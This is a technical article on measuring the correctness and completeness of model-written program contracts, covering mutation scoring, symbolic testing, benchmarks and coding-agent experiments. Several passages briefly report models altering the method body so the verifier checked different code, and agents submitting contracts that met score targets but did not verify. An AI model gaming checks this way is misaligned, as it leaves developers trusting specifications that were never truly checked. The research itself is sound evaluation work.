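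One draft contract was for a program that checks whether an array is sorted, apart from a possible rotation. Its precondition required at least two elements, although the task allows shorter arrays. Its postcondition was a one-way implication, so a program could satisfy it by always answering "false". The system exposed the fault in the postcondition when it found that the contract also accepts "false" for the test input 1, 2, 3. This test missed the fault in the precondition because the input has three elements, and only a test with an empty or single-element array could have exposed it.

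Feng and colleagues generated contracts for 188 of VERINA's 189 tasks and compared each with the benchmark's reference contract. They asked Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, to prove two equivalences:

P_gen ⟺ P_ref

P_gen ⟹ (Q_gen ⟺ Q_ref)

The second compares the postconditions only on allowed inputs, so a difference on excluded inputs doesn't count. Where Aristotle found no proof, the researchers inspected the contracts themselves.

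| Result | Contracts |
|---|---|
| equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| the reference was at fault | 16 |
| slightly different precondition, for example one that allows more inputs | 14 |
| ambiguous description with several defensible readings | 3 |
| postcondition with a rule nobody asked for, such as a tie-breaking rule | 2 |
| wrong | 3 |

The paper treats the first four groups as correct or defensible. These total 183 contracts, or 97%, although it also gives a figure of 169, which excludes the 14 contracts with different preconditions.

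The model judge had accepted seven faulty contracts, and property-based testing caught two of them. The other five are too strict. Two add unrequested rules, and three are wrong because they are too strict in edge cases. One of those three applies an input limit to the output. Testing couldn't expose the five because the test cases happened to stay within their limits.

The method explains this lopsided result. The system can generate any number of wrong outputs to expose a weak contract, but exposing an over-restrictive one requires a correct output that the contract rejects, and correct outputs come only from the handful of test cases.

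The researchers also ran the checks on VERINA's own references. Testing found 13 faults in nine minutes on a laptop, and adding Aristotle raised the total to 16, or 8.5% of the 189. Twelve postconditions were too weak and four were wrong. VERINA's developers have acknowledged and corrected 15 of the 16. The four wrong postconditions are far fewer than the 12 infeasible contracts in *WybeCoder*, perhaps because a proof of infeasibility can use any input the precondition allows, however unusual, whereas the tests cover only the benchmark's own inputs.

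Faulty references distort any measure of over-restriction. If a reference is too weak, a contract that gets the task right is stronger than the reference and will look too strict. An automatic comparison would have held 16 contracts against the model because of the benchmark's mistakes, more than three times the five that were its own. (An audit of CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), also flagged many references.)

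### When tightening goes too far

The check that a contract rejects every output except the expected one assumes that each input has a single right answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, which holds for many programming exercises. If a task allows several answers, the check fails a correct contract, and the easiest way to pass is to add a tie-breaking rule. Feng and colleagues attribute the two unrequested rules to a preference for contracts that allow only one output.

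In the earlier search, if the array is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number is 20, positions 1, 2 and 3 are right and the other four outputs from −1 to 5 are wrong.

| What the postcondition requires | Outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected (of 4) | Right outputs accepted (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| any position in the array | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| a position that holds 20 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 |
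| the first position that holds 20 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The middle row's contract rejects wrong outputs that the top row's accepts, but the only additional outputs the bottom row's contract rejects are correct. Completeness is the same in the last two rows, so a score that counts rejected wrong outputs can't show that the final step was a mistake. Silva and colleagues' definition of strength even favours the bottom row, because only that contract accepts a single output.

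The same trade-off seems to arise when models write contracts. Endres and colleagues got correct postconditions more often when they asked for ones that covered only one aspect of the behaviour, and Qian and colleagues suspected that some of their fuller contracts had become too strict.

How much an unrequested rule matters depends on how the contract is used. Feng and colleagues consider their two cases harmless, since a program that returns the first match is also correct when any match will do. That is reasonable if the contract is used only to produce one program. But if the contract is used to judge other people's programs, the extra rule is a serious fault because it will reject some correct ones.

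A direct way to check whether a contract has been fitted to one program is to try it on a very different one. Some of the agents in *Vero* did this without intending to. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and its reference implementation uses the Hungarian algorithm, which takes 409 lines in Lean. Three agents replaced it with 164 lines that try every possible assignment, and proved that their version meets all 19 specifications. Their version would be far too slow for real use, but it shows that the specifications don't depend on the reference's algorithm.

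## Scoring contracts against mutants and known-buggy code

Checking a second correct program against a contract can reveal that the contract is too strict, and checking wrong programs can reveal that it is too weak. An engineer can easily make a wrong program by adding a small fault to one that meets the contract. The engineer then runs the check again with the contract unchanged. If the check fails, the contract rules out that fault. If it succeeds, the contract accepts a program that its author may not have wanted.

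Software testers use this technique, mutation testing, to judge sets of tests. Each faulty copy is a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and otherwise the mutant survives. With a contract in place of the tests, the mutation score is

number of mutants the contract rejects / number of mutants.

Coverage checks in model checking alter a system in a similar way, but to find the parts that a formula leaves unconstrained.

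*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes the simplest use of mutants. An engineer had written a long specification for SimpleMultiSig, a blockchain program in which a bug could be very costly. The engineer then made 32 faulty versions of the program and ran the prover on each to make sure the proof failed. A successful proof would have meant a mistake in the specification or the prover.

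### Five buggy sorts

Suppose a method takes a list of integers and returns a new list in ascending order. For the list [2, 3, 1, 2], it should return [1, 2, 2, 3]. The table shows what five faulty versions return for this list and which postconditions catch each version.

| Faulty version | Result | sorted | sorted and same length | sorted and a rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns an empty list | [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
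| returns the input unchanged | [2, 3, 1, 2] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| returns all zeros | [0, 0, 0, 0] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| sorts but removes duplicates | [1, 2, 3] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| sorts but drops the last element | [1, 2, 2] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| **Score** | | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The postcondition `true` rejects none of the five faulty versions. A stronger postcondition rejects everything a weaker one rejects, so its score on the same pool is at least as high. The length clause raises the score from 1 to 4 only because three of the faults change the length.

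Insertion sort moves a number left while its left neighbour is larger. A sixth mutant could change `>` to `>=` in this comparison, so that the number also moves past equal neighbours. Equal integers are indistinguishable, so the result is always the same. This is an equivalent mutant, and no postcondition that accepts the original program can reject it. The best possible score drops to 5 of 6, or 83%, although the contract has no gap. Someone who sees only the 83% can't tell whether the contract is weak or the pool contains an equivalent mutant.

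### Mutants that must fail a test

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Endres and colleagues get round this by using tests. They admit a mutant to the pool only if its output differs from that of the reference implementation on at least one test input. Any two mutants must also differ from each other on some test, so that ten versions of the same bug don't count ten times. Their bug-completeness score for a postcondition Q is

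|{c ∈ C : Q(i, c(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |C|

where T is the set of test inputs, C is the set of mutants and c(i) is what mutant c returns for input i. They score only postconditions that accept the reference implementation's output on every test. Without this condition, `false` would get full marks.

With [2, 3, 1, 2] as the test input, the five faulty sorts stay in the pool and the `>=` mutant drops out, so the best score is 5 of 5 again. But the rule also drops a faulty mutant if the tests don't expose its fault. If the only test input is [2, 1], the version that removes duplicates returns the right answer and drops out too. A postcondition that requires a sorted result with the same values as the input, ignoring how often each occurs, then rejects all four remaining mutants and gets a perfect score, even though it accepts a program that loses duplicates. With [2, 3, 1, 2], it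 gets 4 of 5.

Most mutation tools follow fixed rules, such as replacing + with −. Endres and colleagues thought that such mutants are too close to the original to represent real bugs, because people also introduce bugs by choosing a different kind of loop or the wrong library function. So they had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and kept those that failed a test, which they call natural bugs. For problems with few natural bugs, they had the model write another 200 solutions with a deliberate error. After removing duplicates, they had between 4 and 233 mutants per problem, with a median of 55.

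### Broad and narrow postconditions

In 2023, Endres and colleagues used this pool to score postconditions written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model StarChat, all now old. The models worked on 164 short Python problems with an average of 775 tests each. When simply prompted for a postcondition, the models tended to describe everything the function does. A simpler prompt requested a postcondition that covers only one aspect. The table gives GPT-4's results when it saw only the problem description.

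| | Full prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions that are correct on the tests | 63% | 77% |
| Problems with at least one correct postcondition in ten tries | 144 of 164 | 158 of 164 |
| Average share of mutants that a correct postcondition rejects | 85% | 52% |
| Postconditions that reject every mutant | 35% | 9% |

One problem requires a program to replace each space in a text with an underscore, but to replace a run of more than two spaces with a single dash. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 required only that the result contain no spaces, which is correct but accepts many wrong results. With the full prompt, GPT-4 tried to describe the whole result but forbade two underscores in a row, which is the correct output for two consecutive spaces.

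Showing the models the reference code did not significantly change correctness. It raised the average completeness score by 5%, which was not quite significant either (p = 0.06). Endres and colleagues read the postconditions and found that more of them reimplemented the reference code, so part of the gain may come from copying.

The researchers also sorted 900 of GPT-4's simple postconditions into categories by hand. Type checks, such as requiring the result to be an integer, occurred in 47% of them but rejected only 27% of the mutants on average. Equalities, such as requiring the first element to be twice the input, occurred in 17.5% and rejected 89%. Bounds, such as "at least zero", occurred in 31% and rejected 34%. The problems came with type hints, so the mutants seldom returned the wrong type and type checks rejected few of them. Most of StarChat's correct postconditions seemed to be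 only type checks, which helps explain its low scores.

For every model and prompt, the score was lower on natural bugs alone than on the whole pool, which also included bugs that GPT-3.5 had inserted on purpose. GPT-4's postconditions from the full prompt rejected 81% of the natural bugs and 85% of all the bugs. For the simple prompt, the figures were 40% and 52%. The inserted bugs were easier to catch, so they raised the scores of weak postconditions in particular. Endres and colleagues kept them because natural bugs are hard to collect, but the comparison shows that adding crude mutants to the pool can raise every score.

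### MutDafny

If the code comes with a proof, a verifier can replace the tests and check each mutant on every allowed input. Amaral and colleagues' tool MutDafny does this for Dafny. They reduced 147 mutation rules from tools for other languages to 30 distinct rules that suit Dafny. To learn what mistakes Dafny programmers make, they also read 1,475 code changes whose descriptions suggested a correction. Reversing corrections gave them ten more rules, which produce realistic bugs. Some of the 40 rules replace one comparison with another, swap neighbouring statements, or replace a variable with another of the same type.

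They applied the rules to 794 Dafny programs, mostly from GitHub projects, including Amazon's encryption library.

| Outcome | Mutants |
|---|---|
| verifier rejects the mutant | 76,517 |
| mutant survives | 30,459 |
| mutant is not a valid program | 10,996 |
| verifier runs out of time | 486 |
| **Total** | 118,458 |

The score, which excludes invalid mutants and timeouts, averaged 82% across programs. Pooling all the mutants gives 72%, because programs with many mutants tended to score lower. A mutant can survive because the contract is weak or because the mutant is equivalent to the original program. Neither figure separates these cases, so somebody had to read the surviving mutants.

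Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and inspected all 284 surviving mutants in methods that have a postcondition, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 (55%) were equivalent to the original program and 77 (27%) survived because of a weak contract. They could not classify the other 50. The 77 came from five weak contracts, including the one for common elements and the one for inserting a value into a search tree. After they strengthened these contracts, the verifier rejected all 77 mutants. Other researchers had already found three of the five weaknesses by different means, which is some evidence that the method finds real weaknesses.

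The number of surviving mutants doesn't measure how serious a gap in a contract is. Two methods that return common elements had the same gap in their contracts, a one-way implication. In one method 11 surviving mutants revealed it, and in the other only 2 did. A contract with a high score may therefore still have a serious fault, and one surviving mutant can be enough to reveal it.

Mutants made by the ten new rules survived more often (31%) than those made by the older rules (24%). Amaral and colleagues take this as a reason to use rules tailored to Dafny, but equivalent mutants may explain part of the difference. Of the mutants with two neighbouring statements swapped, 60% survived, and swapping statements that don't depend on each other doesn't change the program's behaviour.

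Loop invariants complicate the score further. Amaral and colleagues count them as part of the specification, and a mutant inherits them from the original program. Suppose the Dafny insertion sort keeps its invariants but loses the clause in its contract about keeping the same elements. A mutant that overwrites one number with another then satisfies the contract as long as the result is in order, but the verifier rejects it because it breaks the invariant about the elements. That rejection counts toward the weakened contract's score, even though the caller sees only the contract and gains nothing from the invariant.

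### Timeouts that count as detections

FormalBench is a benchmark in which language models write contracts for Java methods. Its completeness rate is also a mutation score. A tool called Major makes small changes to the method, the verifier OpenJML checks the contract against each changed version, and the rate is the share of versions that fail verification. *KBSpec* (2026), which has language models write Java contracts with the help of a growing knowledge base, reports this rate for contracts that verify.

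The completeness rate counts a mutant as detected whenever verification fails, even if the cause is unrelated to the contract. Misu and colleagues point out that this includes timeouts. Suppose a method has ten mutants, and the verifier rejects four, accepts three and times out on three. The completeness rate is 7 of 10, or 70%. MutDafny leaves out timeouts, so its score would be 4 of 7, or 57%. A contract can therefore score higher under the completeness rate because the solver times out on it. Only 0.4% of the mutants in the MutDafny study timed out, so the choice hardly mattered there, but it can matter a great deal for contracts with complicated formulas.

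The rate also counts failed safety checks. Misu and colleagues computed it for the Java method that swaps the case of a letter, which has 33 mutants. The empty contract `ensures true` accepts every result, yet it scored 0.09, or three mutants, because OpenJML could not prove a range check in the mutated code. The exact postcondition scored only 0.94 because two mutants behave exactly like the original. The effective scale for this method therefore runs from 0.09 to 0.94, and the limits would differ for another method.

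When Misu and colleagues removed the overly strict precondition from the model's contract for this method, the rate rose from 0.36 to just 0.39. The difference is one mutant, which failed only because of the range check.

A rate computed only over verified contracts can also mislead when few contracts pass verification. In FormalBench's results, the model CodeLlama-34B has a completeness rate of 100% but a success rate of 0.1%.

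### Mutants of code from real projects

Short exercises are easier to specify than code that depends on the rest of a project, so *POSTCONDBENCH* takes its 420 methods from 121 open-source Python and Java projects. Its builders make some mutants with fixed rules that change one thing, such as returning nothing in place of a value. For others, they blank out a line containing a condition, a loop header or a call and have GPT-4o mini write a faulty replacement. They keep a mutant only if it fails one of the project's tests, and they discard mutants that crash, because a method that crashes never reaches its postcondition. On average, a Python method has 27 mutants and a Java method has 22.

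A set of postconditions counts as complete only if it accepts the original code on all tests and rejects every mutant. The table gives the percentage chance that a model produces a correct set or a complete set, both in one try and in at least one of five tries. The figures average over three settings, in which the model sees the code, the description or both.

| Model | Correct, one try | Complete, one try | Correct, five tries | Complete, five tries |
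|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 25.5 | 80.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 20.7 | 82.2 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 21.4 | 9.4 | 39.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 22.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.0 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 6.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often, so ranking by correctness alone would swap the top two models. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

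Some failures had little to do with understanding the method. In a sample of 50 incorrect answers from the two best models, 54% misused the contract language or a library. When the researchers added a short syntax guide and gave GPT-5 both code and description, its rate of correct answers rose from 52.0% to 76.7% and its rate of complete answers from 29.8% to 40.0%.

They also read 50 cases in which a correct answer had failed to catch a mutant. In 39 of them, the postcondition constrained the return value too loosely. For a function that computes the distance between two points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's postcondition required the result to be a decimal number that is at least zero, and zero exactly when the points coincide. A mutant that starts its running total at 1 instead of 0 satisfies this postcondition whenever the points differ. GPT-5's postcondition caught the mutant because it required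 the result to equal the value given by the distance formula.

Completeness scores depend on which mutants are in the pool and how many there are. Dropping any single fixed rule changed the average score by less than one percentage point, but dropping a whole family of mutants had a larger effect. Without the mutants written by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 29.4% instead of 20.7%, and GPT-5 30.9% instead of 25.5%. GPT-5 would still have led, but by 1.5 points instead of 4.8. A larger pool also gives a contract more chances to fail under all-or-nothing scoring. With a random tenth of the mutants, GPT-5 scored 33.1%.

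The pool also favours methods that can be specified. When a model failed to write a complete postcondition, experts tried, and the builders removed the 87 of 297 Python methods and 24 of 234 Java methods for which this proved impractical. Many of the removed methods either run several tasks at once or return iterators, which a postcondition would use up by reading them.

### The reference decides what counts as a bug

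Requiring a mutant to fail a test removes most equivalent mutants, but it also treats every departure from the expected output as a bug. One method in *POSTCONDBENCH* returns the points closest to a given origin, in any order. One of its mutants sorts all the points instead of using a heap, so it returns the right points in a different order. The test accepted only one order, so the mutant failed and was counted as a bug. A postcondition that correctly allows any order would have lost a point for accepting this mutant. *POSTCONDBENCH* identified two such mutants and removed them by hand.

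The problem affects every task with several right answers. If a task asks for any matching index and the reference returns the first, a mutant that returns the last would be counted as a bug. An over-restrictive contract that requires the first match would then score higher than one that correctly accepts any match.

A faulty reference distorts the score more. For example, the maximum routine's loop might stop one element early, and a contract might copy this behaviour. One of the usual mutations changes the loop's bound and repairs the routine. The contract rejects the repaired version and earns a point for it, while a contract that required only a result taken from the array would accept both versions and earn nothing.

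With too few tests, wrong contracts can pass and be included in the comparison. Endres and colleagues repeated their evaluation with HumanEval, an older collection with the same 164 problems but far fewer tests. With these fewer tests, 7% of the successes were false, as measured by GPT-4's chance of producing at least one correct postcondition in ten tries. With the larger set of tests, a manual check of 900 postconditions found wrong verdicts on 1.1% of them, all from one problem whose tests lacked negative inputs.

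### Strengthening the contract instead of breaking the code

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a verified program, mutates the contract instead of the code, and checks whether the program still verifies. For example, a method might return y = x + 1 with the postcondition `y >= x`. If the tool replaces `>=` with `>`, the contract becomes stronger and the program still meets it, so the original contract allows a result the program never produces, y = x. The developer has to decide whether that result would be acceptable.

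IronSpec discards a changed contract if the original implies it, because any program that meets the original also meets the changed version. It also discards changes that make the contract vacuous, then verifies the whole program against each remaining contract. It shows the developer only the contracts that pass and that no other passing contract implies. For preconditions, the tool looks for weaker versions, since a proof that still succeeds with a weaker precondition suggests that the original excludes inputs unnecessarily.

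Goldweber and colleagues give two reasons for changing the contract instead of the code. Contracts are shorter, so there are fewer changes to try, and a verifier can often establish whether one contract implies another, so the tool can discard useless changes automatically. Changing the code would leave many more false alarms for a person to sort out. Of the 61 changed contracts that survived in their evaluation, they judged 13 (21%) to be false alarms. In the MutDafny sample, 55% of the survivors were equivalent mutants. These figures fit the argument, but they aren't directly comparable because the samples contain different programs.

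The method can miss a weak contract because it relies on the existing proof, which may be too weak to verify a stronger contract even if the code satisfies it. The repaired contract for the common-elements method doesn't verify until someone adds an invariant, so IronSpec would discard the repair. Small edits also can't supply a missing clause. For example, changing one operator can't turn "sorted" into "sorted and a rearrangement of the input". When Goldweber and colleagues paired a buggy sort contract with a correct program, none of the 50 changed contracts survived. They attribute this to extra loop invariants in the program.

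A surviving change may also describe incidental behavior of the code, such as a search that happens to return the first match. A developer who adopted every such change would have a postcondition close to the program's strongest one.

IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed all of them. Changing the contract gave hints of bugs in only two of the six systems. One was a file server whose contract allowed a program that always returns an error, a flaw its developers already knew about. The other was a protocol that lets several computers share the duties of one participant in the Ethereum blockchain.

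The hints for five of the bugs came from a check that takes much less computation. It reads the text of a contract and flags outputs that no clause mentions, or postconditions that don't refer to the input. In Amazon's encryption library, this led the researchers to contracts so loose that an encryption method could have satisfied them by returning a single zero byte for any message. Hand-written proofs about specific cases revealed three more bugs, in the blockchain protocol QBFT. Its specification gave a dishonest participant too little freedom in one respect and too much in two others. The errors concealed each other, so the proof succeeded until the researchers corrected the first.

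The small examples took seconds to run, while the largest systems took up to 191 minutes for one part of the specification on a cluster of 21 servers.

### Whether scores predict real bugs

Mutants are a substitute for the bugs people make. *POSTCONDBENCH* uses them because a real bug usually comes with only one faulty version of the code, which is not enough to grade a contract. It cites earlier research that found mutants a reasonable proxy for real faults, but that research concerned tests, not contracts.

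Endres and colleagues also tested the models on 525 real bugs, involving 840 methods, from Defects4J. This is a collection of historical bugs from Java projects, each with the faulty code, the corrected code and the tests that expose the fault. A postcondition caught a bug if it held in all the tests on the corrected code and failed in at least one on the faulty code. GPT-4 and StarChat together caught 64 bugs, or 12%. One was in a text-wrapping function that sometimes produced lines longer than its documented width, which GPT-4 caught by turning that limit into a postcondition.

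In this experiment, the projects' own tests supplied the inputs that trigger each bug. A programmer who didn't know about the bug would first have had to come across such an input, so 12% is a generous figure in that respect. However, a postcondition can stay in the code and catch the fault whenever such an input turns up.

For comparison, the researchers ran Daikon, a tool that infers postconditions by watching a program run, on the faulty code for 101 of the bugs. Only three of its postconditions separated a faulty version from the corrected one, and two of those were wrong. One required a result close to either 1.0 or 1.5, because the tests produced only those values.

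Comparing the two experiments by Endres and colleagues gives a rough test of the score itself. Both used the simple prompt, with and without code.

| Model and prompt | Average share of mutants rejected, Python problems | Real Java bugs caught, of 525 |
|---|---|---|
| StarChat, description only | 24% | 19 |
| StarChat, description and code | 36% | 24 |
| GPT-4, description only | 52% | 35 |
| GPT-4, description and code | 56% | 47 |

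The order is the same in both columns, but the levels are far apart. Postconditions from the best combination rejected more than half of the mutants, while ten tries per method caught only 9% of the real bugs. The Java methods were longer and depended on other code, their comments were often incomplete, and even with the code in the prompt only 39% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct. The right-hand column measures correctness as well as completeness, because an incorrect postcondition can't count as catching a bug. Four pairs of figures from two old models are too few to establish that a contract with a higher mutation score will catch more real bugs. Neither study compared the scores of individual contracts with the bugs they caught.

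## Testing a contract on correct and altered outputs

Mutation scoring requires verifying or running a whole program for every mutant. Another method takes less computation because it scores the contract without the program. It starts from inputs whose correct outputs are known, usually from tests or a reference implementation. For each input, an evaluator uses the verifier to check whether the contract accepts the correct output and rejects an altered one. For a sort, the input [2, 3, 1, 2] has the correct output [1, 2, 2, 3], and an altered output might be [1, 2, 3, 3] or [1, 2, 2].

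### Symbolic testing

Lahiri proposed this method in 2024 for languages such as Dafny and called it symbolic testing. Endres and colleagues had already scored Python postconditions by running them, but many Dafny contracts can't be run. The repaired contract for the common elements of two arrays applies to every integer v, and no loop can try every integer. Contracts may also refer to ghost variables, which exist only for the proof and have no value at run time. A verifier can handle both kinds of contract without running them.

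To test a contract, Lahiri keeps the contract and replaces the method's body with one that fixes the input and the output. For the weak common-elements contract, a test looks like this:

```
method Common(a: array<int>, b: array<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall v :: v in r ==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
  ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |r| ==> r[p] != r[q]
{
  assume {:axiom} a[..] == [3, 4, 5, 6];
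  assume {:axiom} b[..] == [5, 7, 4, 10];
  r := [4, 5];
}
```

The proof succeeds because the contract accepts [4, 5] for these two arrays. If the last line assigns [6] instead, the proof fails because 6 isn't in `b`. If it assigns [4], the proof still succeeds, which shows that the contract doesn't require the output to include every shared element. Lahiri's tool makes up to five altered outputs per test by flipping Booleans, adding or subtracting a random number from 1 to 10, and dropping or inserting list elements. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs for which the proof fails. This contract scored 0.6.

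Lahiri was able to check 64 of the 153 contracts in the collection. With a few exceptions, contracts that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. In three cases, a contract labelled strong rejected an output that the test wrongly listed as correct. One test gave 25 as the cube of 5.

Some of the other contracts were too hard for the verifier, because proving a property for one concrete value can be harder than proving it in general. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the solver has to check every possible divisor up to 96.

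A contract could therefore score higher because the solver failed to reach an answer. Lahiri guards against this by altering outputs only after the verifier has proved that the contract accepts all the correct ones. The two proofs then differ in a single value. He conjectures that the solver would handle both in much the same way, and that a failure on the altered output strongly indicates that the contract rejects it.

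### Four scores instead of one

Spec-Harness, the tool that Misu and colleagues built for Java contracts, replaces this conjecture with a second proof. For each check, OpenJML attempts two proofs in parallel, one that the contract accepts the output and one that it doesn't. If neither succeeds within 300 seconds, the check is undecided and Spec-Harness leaves it out of the score. It also discards checks where both proofs succeed, which contradictory assumptions in a contract's helper methods could cause.

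It also judges the precondition, for which it needs inputs that the method should refuse. Misu and colleagues take these to be inputs on which the reference implementation fails, such as an empty array for a method that reads the first element. For a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q, the four scores are:

PostCorr = |{(i, o) ∈ T : ⊨ P(i) ⟹ Q(i, o)}| / |T|

PostComp = |{(i, o′) ∈ T′ : ⊨ P(i) ∧ ¬Q(i, o′)}| / |T′|

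PreCorr = |{i ∈ I : ⊨ P(i)}| / |I|

PreComp = |{i ∈ F : ⊨ ¬P(i)}| / |F|

Here ⊨ means the verifier proves the formula. T contains inputs paired with their correct outputs, T′ contains the same inputs paired with altered outputs, I contains the inputs alone, and F contains the inputs on which the method fails. All four sets exclude cases the verifier could not decide. A low PostCorr means the postcondition rejects correct outputs, and a low PostComp means it accepts wrong ones. A low PreCorr means the precondition excludes legitimate inputs, and a low PreComp means it admits bad ones.

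The Java method that swaps the case of a letter shows why this helps. Its model-written contract, lightly rearranged, is:

```
//@ requires 'A' <= c && c <= 'z';
//@ ensures 'a' <= c && c <= 'z' ==> 'A' <= \result && \result <= 'Z';
public char changeCase(char c)
```

The contract needs two repairs in opposite directions, a looser precondition and a stricter postcondition, and FormalBench's single score of 0.36 points to neither.

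Suppose the test inputs are a, q, B, + and ~, and the correct outputs are A, Q, b, + and ~. Misu and colleagues alter an integer output by adding or subtracting 1 or 2, or by replacing it with 0. Applied to character codes, this rule turns Q into O, P, R, S or the null character. The contract accepts the four letters and rejects the null character. Across all five inputs, it rejects 4 of the 25 altered outputs.

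| Contract | PreCorr | PostCorr | PostComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| as the model wrote it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| precondition removed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| exact postcondition, old precondition | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| both repairs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

PreComp is undefined here because the method never fails. Each repair raises the score for the clause it fixes, and the scores reach 1.0 only after both repairs. The third row also shows that a strict precondition lowers PostComp, because a contract can't reject a wrong output for an input that its precondition excludes.

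Scoring only the postcondition can hide a useless precondition. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) constructs a contract that scores perfectly on its postcondition tests even though its precondition admits none of the required inputs.

### Scores of contracts that had verified

Misu and colleagues scored the 14,936 contracts that OpenJML had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group were the original method with no contract. Another 5.6% came with code the model had altered, usually in the method body, so the verifier had checked a different program. Both groups received zero on all four scores.

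Only 35.6% of the contracts scored at least 0.75 on both PostCorr and PostComp, meaning that they held on most valid executions and rejected most wrong outputs. On each measure separately, 65.2% reached 0.75 on PostCorr and 40.1% on PostComp, so the main weakness was in rejecting wrong outputs.

The worst case came from Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model. It fills templates to produce many candidate clauses, then deletes those the verifier refutes. It had the highest verification rate in the study, at 94.2% of methods in one benchmark and 66.9% in the other. But a verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulated. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests. Almost none of its contracts reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores. PreComp was still at least 0.75 on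 nearly half of the tasks, because a precondition that rejects every input also rejects the bad ones.

Two doctoral students rated 100 of the contracts without seeing the scores. Spec-Harness's precondition scores agreed well with their ratings, with a kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In 67 of the 100 cases, its combined postcondition criterion matched their verdict on whether the contract was adequate. Most disagreements were over contracts whose preconditions rejected valid inputs, a fault this criterion doesn't fully capture.

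On the 55 contracts for which FormalBench's completeness rate was defined, it correlated more strongly with the students' ratings of completeness (0.72) than PostComp did (0.45). It did so even though only 27% of its detections came from a postcondition that rejected a mutant. The rest were timeouts and other failures in the mutated code. The single score may therefore be better for ranking contracts, while the four scores help with repairing them.

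### Giving the scores to coding agents

Misu and colleagues tested this use on three agents: Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, and their own agent VeriAct, also running GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent wrote contracts for 120 methods from each of two benchmarks, with at most ten tool calls per method. In half of the runs, the agent could call a tool that printed the four scores. The researchers then judged the final contracts on tests that the agents had not seen. In the table, "adequate" means that the contract verified and reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores.

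| Agent and benchmark | Adequate, without scores | Adequate, with scores | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 57% | 63% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
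| VeriAct, FormalBench | 25% | 28% | 87% | 68% |

The share of adequate contracts rose in all six comparisons, but the gain was statistically significant only in Codex's two comparisons and in Claude Code's on SpecGenBench. In most runs, fewer contracts verified, because a stronger contract is harder to prove within ten calls. On 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a contract that met the target scores but didn't verify.

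### Assertions in calling code

Instead of altering outputs, one can ask whether the contract allows only the right output. Lahiri considered this check but decided against it because it gives only a yes or no and would fail even the repaired common-elements contract, which allows the right elements in either order.

An assertion after a call performs much the same check, because the verifier uses only the method's contract to reason about the call. To handle tasks with several correct answers, Faria and colleagues, who had language models annotate 110 Dafny programs, listed all the answers in the assertion. When their binary search looks for 4 in the array 1, 4, 4, 6, the test asserts that the returned index is 1 or 2.

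These assertions caught weak contracts that the verifier had accepted for the method itself. In one attempt at a linear search, Claude Opus 4.5 specified what a result of −1 means and what a result of zero or more means. It left out other negative numbers, so the contract also allowed −2. The method's body verified, but every test assertion failed, even the one for a value that occurs exactly once. Adding a clause that kept the result between −1 and the last index made all of them pass.

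Of the 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 that Faria and colleagues examined, only 7 were of this kind, but those are the ones a developer without tests would have accepted. No postcondition in the final contracts was weaker than the experts'.

These assertions can't detect a contract that guarantees too much or accepts too many inputs, so Faria and colleagues also wrote tests that should fail. For example, one of the final contracts accepted an empty array, although the method's description requires a non-empty one.

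A precondition is too loose if Dafny accepts a call it should reject, such as the call on the unsorted array 2, 1 in the binary search test. Faria and colleagues used only four programs to try tests that should fail, and they had already found the faults in those programs by hand. Their experiment therefore shows that such tests can expose the faults, but not how often a developer would think to write them.

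A failed assertion may also be a false alarm. More than half of the 110 programs needed hints for the solver, especially in the test code. For instance, Dafny could prove that a method reports 10 as not prime only after the test included a hint that 10 is divisible by 2.

### Model scores on two benchmarks

*Verus-SpecGym* takes its 581 tasks and both kinds of test from Codeforces, a programming contest site where participants try to break each other's programs with awkward inputs, known as hacks. If the site rejects a hack as invalid, the benchmark gains an input that the precondition should reject. If the site accepts it, the site runs the attacked program on it and judges the output, which gives either a right or a wrong output for testing the postcondition. Each problem has 55 wrong outputs on average, many of them from people's real mistakes.

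The evaluator first tries to prove that the contract accepts or rejects each case. If it can prove neither, it compiles the contract into Rust code and runs it. This works because the quantifiers in these contracts usually range over a limited set, such as the positions of an array.

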